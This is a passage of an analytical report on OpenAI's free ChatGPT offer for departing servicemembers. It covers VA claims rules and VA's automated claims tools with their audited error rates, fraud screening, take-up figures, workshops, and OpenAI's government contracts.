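Whether the accreditation rules cover ChatGPT is less clear. Under 38 U.S.C. § 5901, no "individual" may act as an agent or attorney in the "preparation, presentation, or prosecution" of a claim without VA's recognition. ChatGPT isn't an individual, and the veteran signs and submits the claim, which would make it closer to a self-help book or a word processor than to an agent. But unlike a book, ChatGPT can ask about the veteran's own condition and then draft the statement, which looks a lot like preparation.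 OpenAI also advertises help with benefits paperwork, so it can't easily call this use unexpected.

The first reading seems stronger for ChatGPT as OpenAI sells it. A company that put its own brand on a chatbot and charged veterans for each finished claim would have a much weaker case, because the fee would be for the claim. VA could reduce the doubt by publishing guidance on where general information ends and claim preparation begins.

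Whatever the legal answer, veterans who rely on ChatGPT lose a protection. VA can withdraw a representative's accreditation for incompetence or dishonesty, but it has no similar power over a chatbot.

### Free software or a free representative

There is a strong case for using free AI help instead of companies that charge thousands of dollars. Much of what those companies sell is explanation and form-filling, and ChatGPT can do both for free at any hour. A veteran who already understands the four parts of a claim is also harder to frighten into signing a contract. Champion responded to his brother's bill by working with fellow Stanford students on a claims tool with a chatbot. Applicants click on a picture of a human body to show where it hurts. That is a sensible place to start, because veterans know their own pain well but usually know very little about VA's categories.

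Veterans can get free help from an accredited representative at a veterans service organization, or from a state or county veterans service officer, instead of relying on a chatbot or paying a $20,000 bill. With the veteran's authorization, a representative can see the VA file, submit documents and speak to VA about the case. Someone who has handled hundreds of claims may also notice a condition the veteran didn't think to mention.

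Veterans can have difficulty getting enough of a representative's time. Fifteen minutes at a TAP briefing cannot replace a consultation, and representatives vary in skill and workload. ChatGPT is most useful where this help is limited. A veteran could use it to build a timeline and a list of questions, then take both to a representative, who could spend the appointment on the difficult parts of the claim.

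A careful veteran with a simple presumptive condition and good medical records may be able to file a claim using just ChatGPT and VA's instructions. Veterans need a person's help when a claim has been denied, involves a disputed medical opinion or combines several conditions. They also need it when they can't bring themselves to describe the claim in full, as often happens after sexual assault.

People may decide not to use an accredited representative because ChatGPT seems good enough. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having ChatGPT point to VA's directory of accredited representatives whenever someone asks about a disability claim.

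### Automated Decision Support

IBM provides VA's main claims software, Automated Decision Support, under a $485 million contract, according to The War Horse. The software searches a veteran's file and federal records for relevant evidence and summarizes it for the employee who decides the rating. Paul Shute, a former director of benefits automation at VA, told the site that gathering and making sense of evidence used to take about 86% of the time a claim was pending. The software now covers more than 170 of VA's diagnostic codes.

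A summary could therefore save a lot of time, but it can also leave out the page that would have won the claim.

In 2023, VA's inspector general examined 60 summary sheets that the early version had produced for high blood pressure claims, in two batches of 30. According to *VA's Automated Benefits System Made Errors* (2023), 37% of the first batch and 57% of the second were deficient, and the inaccuracies led staff to the wrong decision on more than a quarter of the 60 claims. In its own report, *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023), the inspector general stressed that the sheet "does not relieve claims processors of their duty" to look for evidence themselves. VA says it has since made several improvements, and the inspector general accepted its progress in December 2025.

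People who work with the system still report mistakes. Jason Anderson, who rated claims for VA until May 2025, found it "really hit or miss." He got through more claims but often had to find what the software had missed. In July, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reported that Representative Nikki Budzinski had heard from VA employees about claims technology producing incorrect information. Two months later, *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) covered the case of a man who lost his job at VA after writing an agency-approved blog about data that he said showed an AI tool hurting veterans' claims.

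In November, the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism published its own investigation, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026). In it, VA employees said that an automated tool for speeding up claims makes mistakes that can delay benefits or lead to denials. Employees are well placed to see such mistakes, but their accounts can't show how common the mistakes are across the system.

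VA usually answers that people remain in charge. "The automation will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim," Devlin told lawmakers, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. That matches Shute's description of disability ratings, but it doesn't hold for every VA benefit. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that software had handled some survivors' claims from start to finish. It also found at least 8,000 decisions or letters with faults such as incomplete summaries of the evidence. Most of the faults were in the paperwork, but at least 2% of the decisions contained legal errors, and the improper payments came to an estimated $2.7 million. VA also checked the automated claims less rigorously than the others.

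Human review helps only if the reviewer has time to question the software's output. Derek Debus, a lawyer who handles veterans' cases, told NOTUS that some overworked staff have an incentive to think, "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve."

People make mistakes without AI too, sometimes by overruling software that was right. VA OIG estimated that staff made 9,900 unwarranted or unjustified overrides of warnings and calculator results in VA's rating system between April and September 2024. Removing the automation would bring back some errors as well as delays.

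Thomas's statement in July 2026 summarized GAO's earlier work and was not a new audit. Thomas's main warning about generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, was that even a system's designers may not fully understand how it produces an output, so VA may struggle to detect errors or misuse. VA had implemented 28 of the 43 recommendations GAO had made on disability compensation since 2021. VA's list of AI uses across the department had grown from 40 in 2023 to 367 in December 2025.

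VA has also reported that generative AI will be capable of "preliminary adjudication", which goes well beyond summarizing a file. One planned program, Smart Ratings Recommendation, would have proposed a rating for staff to approve, but VA told The War Horse that it had paused the program indefinitely. Congress may want more detail, as the July text of the Take Care of America's Veterans Act has a section on a plan for using automation to process claims (Congressional Record, 2026).

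### How often VA gets claims right

In spring 2026, VA decided about 94% of individual medical issues correctly, against a target of 98%. It processed about 84% of whole claims without any errors.

The two percentages are consistent because most claims cover several conditions. If VA gets each issue right 94% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all three issues right on a three-issue claim is 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 83%. An error doesn't always cost the veteran money, but a veteran with many conditions has more reason to read the whole letter closely.

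VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told The War Horse that the accuracy rate for individual issues had been below target for years, and that it had fallen to 90% at the end of the Biden administration and risen under President Trump. It had been close to 97% in early 2022, before the PACT Act brought in many more claims and thousands of new staff. NOTUS put the rate for whole claims at about 83% by August, up from around 79% in 2024. On VA's own figures, accuracy improved while the backlog (claims pending for more than 125 days) fell from over 400,000 to about 70,000. This is hard to reconcile with the Howard Center's headline that errors are soaring.

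But those figures come from VA's checks of its own work. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits for the inspector general, told NOTUS that VA uses a limited checklist, while her auditors look for any departure from policy or law. "We find a higher error rate," she said. If VA has used the same checklist throughout, the trend in its figures may still be right even if they understate errors.

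VA's denial rate rose from 35% of claims in fiscal year 2024 to 38% in fiscal year 2025 and 39% in the last three months of 2025. In those three months, VA completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same period two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. Employees told NOTUS that pressure to meet targets was causing mistakes. That is plausible, but the higher denial rate doesn't prove it. The mix of claims may have changed, for example if veterans with the clearest PACT Act cases filed first.

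The number of pending higher-level reviews has also doubled since January 2025. Devlin told Congress that veterans were still appealing about 11% of decisions, but the same rate can produce more appeals when VA decides more claims. In its House testimony, *PACT Act Implementation*, the VFW asked VA to make accurate decisions as well as quick ones.

Veterans have good reason to check a denial letter, and ChatGPT may be more useful here for reading than for writing. It can list the evidence a veteran submitted and mark what the letter doesn't mention. It may miss some evidence, just as VA's software may, so the veteran still needs to look at the pages.

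### Screening for fraud and repeated wording

VA is also developing a tool to detect fraud in DBQs. Private clinicians can fill in these forms for veterans, and VA suspects that some companies produce them in bulk. VA's inspector general had recommended a system for digitally analyzing the forms and marked that recommendation as implemented in May 2025. Air Force Times reported that the new tool would use Microsoft software to look for patterns in language or omissions. According to MyBaseGuide, a site for military families, similar or repeated "boilerplate" language across forms is one pattern that could lead to a closer look.

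VA said in a statement of 16 June 2026 that it had not yet deployed the tool, which "is not an AI tool" and relies on people to enter and analyze data. It also said that the tool would apply only to new forms and that no veteran would lose a claim or benefit because of it. The statement refers to "patterns" but doesn't mention repeated wording. It appears below a critical opinion article, *The VA and Artificial Intelligence* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

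Staff already check DBQs by hand. According to Devlin's testimony, they compare each form with the rest of the evidence and look for improper changes before a decision, and they can refer suspicious forms to the inspector general.

Some of the warning signs are broad. The inspector general found at least one indicator of potential fraud risk in 69% of nearly 32,000 claims completed in 2022. One sign is that the examiner is more than 100 miles from the veteran's home, which is normal for some rural veterans. Such common signs can help staff decide what to read first, but they are poor evidence that any one form is fraudulent.

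Text from ChatGPT could plausibly add to the false alarms, though this is an inference and VA has not said that it is targeting such text. Language models often give similar answers to similar requests. If many veterans with bad knees asked ChatGPT to describe their symptoms and their doctors copied the text onto DBQs, unrelated forms could contain nearly identical sentences. The risk should be lower for a veteran's own statement, because VA's description of the tool covers only DBQs.

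A mechanic who uses ChatGPT to draft a statement can make it more convincing, and less like anyone else's, by putting back details that only they would know, such as the truck, the month, and the sergeant who drove them to the clinic. The doctor should fill in the Disability Benefits Questionnaire (DBQ) from the examination.

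## The push for wider use in late 2026

On 11 November 2026, Veterans Day, OpenAI published its first count of redemptions and announced more workshops. On 30 November, Graham reported that the company wanted ChatGPT to become a resource for veterans dealing with benefits, new careers and civilian life. People have redeemed the offer, but the count is small compared with the number eligible. OpenAI has not yet published evidence of how the free year affected those who redeemed it.

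### What the 20,000 figure counts

OpenAI titled its post "20,000 veterans are using ChatGPT to build what comes next", but wrote in the text that more than 20,000 people, some of them still serving, had redeemed a free year since the launch.

Redeeming takes an identity check and a few clicks, so the total includes anyone who signed up and never came back, and anyone who cancelled early and lost access. It also includes people who redeemed on the first day, whose free year had run out by the time OpenAI published the post. The number of people using a free year that day must have been lower than the total, but OpenAI didn't say by how much.

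If 200,000 people leave the military each year, about 3% of those eligible redeemed the offer in its first year. The offer covers people up to a year before or after separation, so anyone leaving between November 2024 and November 2027 was eligible at some point in that first year. Over those three years, that is about 600,000 people.

This calculation is a little unfair to OpenAI. Someone who left the military in mid-November 2024 had only a few days to redeem the offer before the window closed, and someone leaving in late 2027 has just become eligible and may redeem it next year. If redemptions continue at 20,000 a year while 200,000 people leave each year, about 10% of each year's group will eventually redeem the offer. This assumes the first year was typical, which it may not have been, because the launch received national press coverage.

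| Group | If 200,000 leave a year | If 150,000 leave a year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone eligible at some point in the first year | 3.3% of 600,000 | 4.4% of 450,000 |
| One year's leavers, if the pace holds | 10% of 200,000 | 13% of 150,000 |

Most eligible people have not taken the offer. Some probably never heard of it, since they have to find it themselves. By contrast, the VFW's representatives reached 37,000 people in 2024 through TAP's mostly compulsory classes. Others may have decided that the free version of ChatGPT was enough, or preferred a different chatbot. The take-up rate is therefore a better measure of how many new veterans wanted this subscription and knew they could have it than of how many use AI.

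### Workshops and partners

By OpenAI's count, OpenAI Academy and its partners had also run at least 13 training sessions by then and planned another seven by the end of December. Almost 1,000 people from what the company calls the "military community" had attended. That group is broader than the one eligible for the free year, because some of the workshops were open to spouses and to veterans who left the service long ago.

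Much of the work has gone through two partners. Veterans Forge, a veterans' group, completed a six-event series with the Academy. NPower, the technology-training nonprofit, has hosted workshops in several cities. The AI Collective's chapter in Hampton Roads, the part of Virginia around the Norfolk naval base, helped with several of the Veterans Forge events. These are some of the sessions that OpenAI and its partners advertised or reported:

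| Date in 2026 | Event | Partners | Audience or attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Workshop in Reston, Virginia | Veterans Forge, AI Collective | Nearly 100 veterans and servicemembers |
| 19 June | Workshop for military spouses | Veterans Forge, Regent University, AI Collective | Spouses and other military-connected learners |
| 18 July | Workshop in Los Angeles | NPower | Veterans, servicemembers, reservists and families |
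| 22 August | Workshop for veterans | Veterans Forge, AI Collective | Beginners and more experienced users |
| Late August | Three sessions at the American Legion convention in Louisville, Kentucky | American Legion | More than 80 Legion members |
| 14 November | Event in Nashville, Tennessee | Veterans Forge, Wounded Warrior Project | Announced in advance |

Newsroom America listed four other November events: NPower sessions in St. Louis, Dallas and San Antonio, and a 30-minute online session. The Nashville event brought in Wounded Warrior Project, a large charity for veterans injured or made ill by service since September 11, 2001. Its involvement could matter because those veterans are more likely to have complicated benefits claims and health problems, areas where a chatbot's mistakes can do the most harm.

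The workshops are short. The Reston programme ran for two hours and the Los Angeles one for three. OpenAI Academy's *Empowering Military Spouses Through AI* advertised four hours on everyday life, career growth, learning and communication. An afternoon is enough time to learn how to write a good request and rework a few lines of a résumé, but probably not to learn when to distrust an answer about VA's rules, which takes some knowledge of the rules.

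Everyone who attended the Los Angeles workshop would get breakfast and three months of ChatGPT Plus, worth $60 at $20 a month, according to OpenAI Academy. The subscription makes sense for a spouse, or for a veteran who left the military five years ago, because neither can redeem the free year. It is less clear what someone with a free year would gain, since OpenAI's terms don't allow that offer to be combined with other promotions.

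Veterans are a small part of the Academy's work. It hosted more than 250 events in its first two years, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026), so a dozen or so for the military community would be about 5% of them. One event for schoolteachers, spread over eight cities, drew more than 1,600 people, more than all the veterans' trainings combined.

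In-person sessions have an advantage over a subscription alone. OpenAI says the most valuable part of its training is time to try the tools on their own work with help from peers and mentors. A mentor who reads a veteran's new résumé can ask where a figure like 30% came from. But mentors from a technology company will usually know much less about disability compensation than an accredited representative.

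The American Legion could supply both kinds of knowledge. Its *Today at the national convention* (2026), the schedule for 29 August, listed "AI Training" beside a session on LinkedIn and showed that the convention's claims clinic was continuing. A veteran could use ChatGPT in the training to organize a claim's history, then have someone at the clinic check the result. There is no sign that the organizers connected the two, but it would be easy to try.

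OpenAI's new Community Trainer Program might make that kind of arrangement more common. Under the pilot, which the company announced in September, partner organizations nominate staff, who train in the Academy's curriculum and complete an assessment before leading sessions. OpenAI named schools, workforce organizations, small-business networks and community groups as the intended partners. A veterans service organization seems to fit, and its staff could add the warnings about deadlines and medical evidence that a general course leaves out.

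### From recent leavers to veterans in general

The ambition Graham reported is wider than the free year in two ways.

First, the push concerns veterans in general. Only about 200,000 veterans at any one time are within a year of separation and can redeem the offer, while more than eight million are in the workforce and millions more are retired. Most benefits questions come from people outside that window. Chip, the 80-year-old Marine who drafted his claim with ChatGPT, left the military decades too early to qualify. To reach veterans like him, OpenAI has to rely on the free version, ordinary subscriptions and workshops, or change the offer's terms.

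Second, it includes benefits. OpenAI has listed benefits paperwork as a use of the subscription since the launch, but it has published much less about how that has gone. Two of the three veterans in its anniversary post used ChatGPT to plan or find a civilian career, and the third used it to publish books. None of the published accounts involves a benefits claim, and most of the workshops OpenAI gave details about focused on careers and general skills.

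The difference may have an innocent explanation. A new job makes a better story than a correctly completed form, and veterans may not want to discuss their disabilities in a company's publicity. But someone's use of ChatGPT to prepare for a dozen interviews gives little reason to trust it on the effective date of a claim. If OpenAI wants veterans to use it for benefits, it should publish evidence about that use.

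### Results OpenAI has not published

Along with its count, OpenAI could have published several other results. It should already have the data for the first three:

- **Continued use.** How many people still used ChatGPT in the third, sixth and twelfth months after redeeming, and how often.
- **Who redeemed.** The split between servicemembers and veterans, and how long before or after separation people signed up.
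- **Renewals.** How many of the first users kept paying when their free year ended, and how many of those went on using the subscription.
- **Jobs.** How many found work, how long it took and whether they stayed, compared with similar people who didn't have the free year.
- **Benefits.** How many used ChatGPT for a claim, and what VA decided.
- **Errors.** How often ChatGPT gave wrong or incomplete answers to veterans' questions, with accredited representatives as the judges.
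- **Distress.** How often users showed signs of crisis, and whether ChatGPT directed them to the Veterans Crisis Line.

The renewal figure was not available on 11 November because the first free years had ended only the day before. It will include both people who find Plus worth $20 a month and people who forgot to cancel. OpenAI could roughly separate the two groups by checking how many renewed subscribers opened ChatGPT in the following month.

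Measuring results for jobs and benefits would take more work, since OpenAI would have to ask veterans what happened to them. It would also have to protect their privacy, which searching their conversations for mentions of a disability or suicidal thoughts would invade. A voluntary survey and tests with invented cases would answer most of these questions without anyone reading private chats.

### What the subscriptions are worth to OpenAI

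At $20 a month, 20,000 free years of ChatGPT have a list value of $4.8 million. That is about 0.01% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's account of a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI's actual cost differs from the list value and could be lower. Most people who redeemed the offer would probably not have bought Plus that year, so the company gave up little revenue from them. It still paid for the computing they used, which would be considerable for someone who uploads files and runs long research tasks every day, but close to nothing for someone who forgot about the account.

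Renewal fees also seem too small to be much of a commercial motive. If a tenth of the 20,000 paid for another year, OpenAI would receive $480,000. If all of them did, it would receive $4.8 million, about 0.01% of its revenue. The small sum doesn't excuse the automatic renewal, because $20 a month matters far more to an unemployed veteran than to OpenAI.

One possible reason for the push is that veterans who get used to ChatGPT may keep using it. After a year, a user's account may contain several versions of a résumé, notes on a benefits claim and a long history of conversations, which would make switching to a competitor inconvenient. Veterans also take their habits into new jobs, where an employer may be choosing which AI product to buy. This is an inference about OpenAI's interests, not a reason the company has given. The same reasoning would apply to the free and discounted versions it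 has given students and educators.

OpenAI could also reasonably expect the offer to earn it goodwill. Helping veterans is popular with almost everyone, and less than $5 million is a low price for good publicity. The company faces lawsuits from bereaved families and nine states, but there is no evidence that it designed the offer as a response to them.

OpenAI described the offer as "our small way of saying thank you" and tied it to its mission of making AI benefit everyone. That account has some support, since two employees with military backgrounds pushed for the idea. Goodwill and commercial interest can both explain the offer. Staff may have wanted to help people in a position they remembered well, and executives may have readily agreed to something cheap that was also good for business.

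OpenAI's motive matters to veterans mainly where its interests differ from theirs. For example, OpenAI earns revenue when a veteran forgets to cancel, and it may lose usage when one takes a claim to an accredited representative. Sending reminders before the first charge and routinely referring people to free human help would be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than any statement.

### ChatGPT in the Pentagon and other agencies

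The government is a much larger customer than 20,000 people who recently left the military will be. OpenAI had begun working with the Pentagon before it launched the free-year offer, and that business grew during the offer's first year.

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (February 2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon gives its staff AI tools. It was intended mostly for office work: summarizing policy documents, drafting contracts, writing internal reports and compiling compliance checklists. The product, called ChatGPT Mil, went live on 31 August. Oliverio's *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cleared it for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified.

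GenAI.mil already had about 1.7 million users out of a workforce of 3 million, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article also put the Pentagon's contracts with leading AI companies at up to $200 million each. A $200 million contract would be worth more than forty times the list value of the free years, though the Pentagon may spend much less.

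ChatGPT competes on the platform with Google's Gemini, which was there first, and xAI's Grok, which arrived at about the same time as ChatGPT. A sergeant who leaves the military in 2027 may have used any of the three at work and will lose that access at separation. The free year lets OpenAI offer a familiar replacement to those who used ChatGPT, and it could also win over some who used Gemini.

The privacy rules change when a servicemember moves from ChatGPT Mil to the free year of ChatGPT. OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government's systems and isn't used to train its public or commercial models. With the free year, OpenAI may train on conversations unless the user has switched that off. Someone who has spent a year pasting work documents into ChatGPT Mil could easily do the same with medical records and evaluation reports in the free version. The two versions may have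 similar names and screens, so OpenAI should point out the difference when people redeem the offer.

OpenAI's civilian government business is growing too. In September 2026 it reached a new agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for federal agencies. The earlier agreement gave agencies ChatGPT for $1 each. Under the new one, which runs to the end of 2028, agencies pay half the normal price for what they use, with no minimum spend, and OpenAI waives a monthly licence fee of $15 per user. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, more than a million government employees already had access and the new terms would extend it to about 23 million people across all levels of government.

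Federal agencies and veterans both got ChatGPT free or nearly free, with OpenAI charging more once they had had time to get used to it. Agencies got a discount when the low price ended, whereas veterans go straight to the full price. GSA has professional negotiators and many users to bargain with, while a veteran can only keep the subscription or cancel it. Google and Anthropic also had promotional agreements with GSA, so this is a common way to sell AI to the government and is weak evidence about OpenAI in particular.

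It is harder to establish whether the veterans' offer helps OpenAI win such business, though the two have some connections. Katrina Mulligan, who presented the offer, leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, and Paul Nakasone, who argued for it in public, is a retired general. The Reston workshop took place at the offices of Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to government agencies. OpenAI has said its wider plans for its Pentagon work include improving how servicemembers and their families get health care, which gives it reason to want a good reputation among military families.

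All of this evidence is circumstantial. People who know the military are the obvious choice to present an offer for servicemembers, and borrowing a room from a business contact is hardly suspicious. Price, security testing and the quality of the models probably influenced the Pentagon and GSA far more than a free subscription for servicemembers leaving the military. It seems fair to say only that the offer supports the reputation OpenAI wants with the military and costs the company very little.

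### No announced partnership with VA

Nextgov reported that the free year began without any affiliation with VA or the Department of Defense. The Pentagon has since adopted ChatGPT Mil, but that product is for military work and doesn't help people after they leave the military. As of early December 2026, OpenAI and VA do not appear to have announced any partnership on the free year.

Under a partnership, TAP instructors could mention the offer, which would probably raise take-up more than another year of workshops. VA staff could also test ChatGPT's answers on deadlines and evidence, and tell OpenAI which ones were wrong. But veterans might take VA's involvement as a guarantee that the answers were correct, and the department has already had trouble tracking errors in the AI tools its own staff use. VA could reasonably ask for test results before endorsing ChatGPT.

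VA is meanwhile doing work that could improve ChatGPT's answers without a partnership. The department is working with America.gov, a federal web project, on how AI tools interact with VA's website, and it plans further updates to the site in the new year, according to *VA plans further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration* (Dille, 2026). If chatbots can find the current rule on an official page more reliably, they should be less likely to repeat an old one from a law firm's blog. That would help veterans whichever chatbot they use, including the many who will never qualify for the free year.
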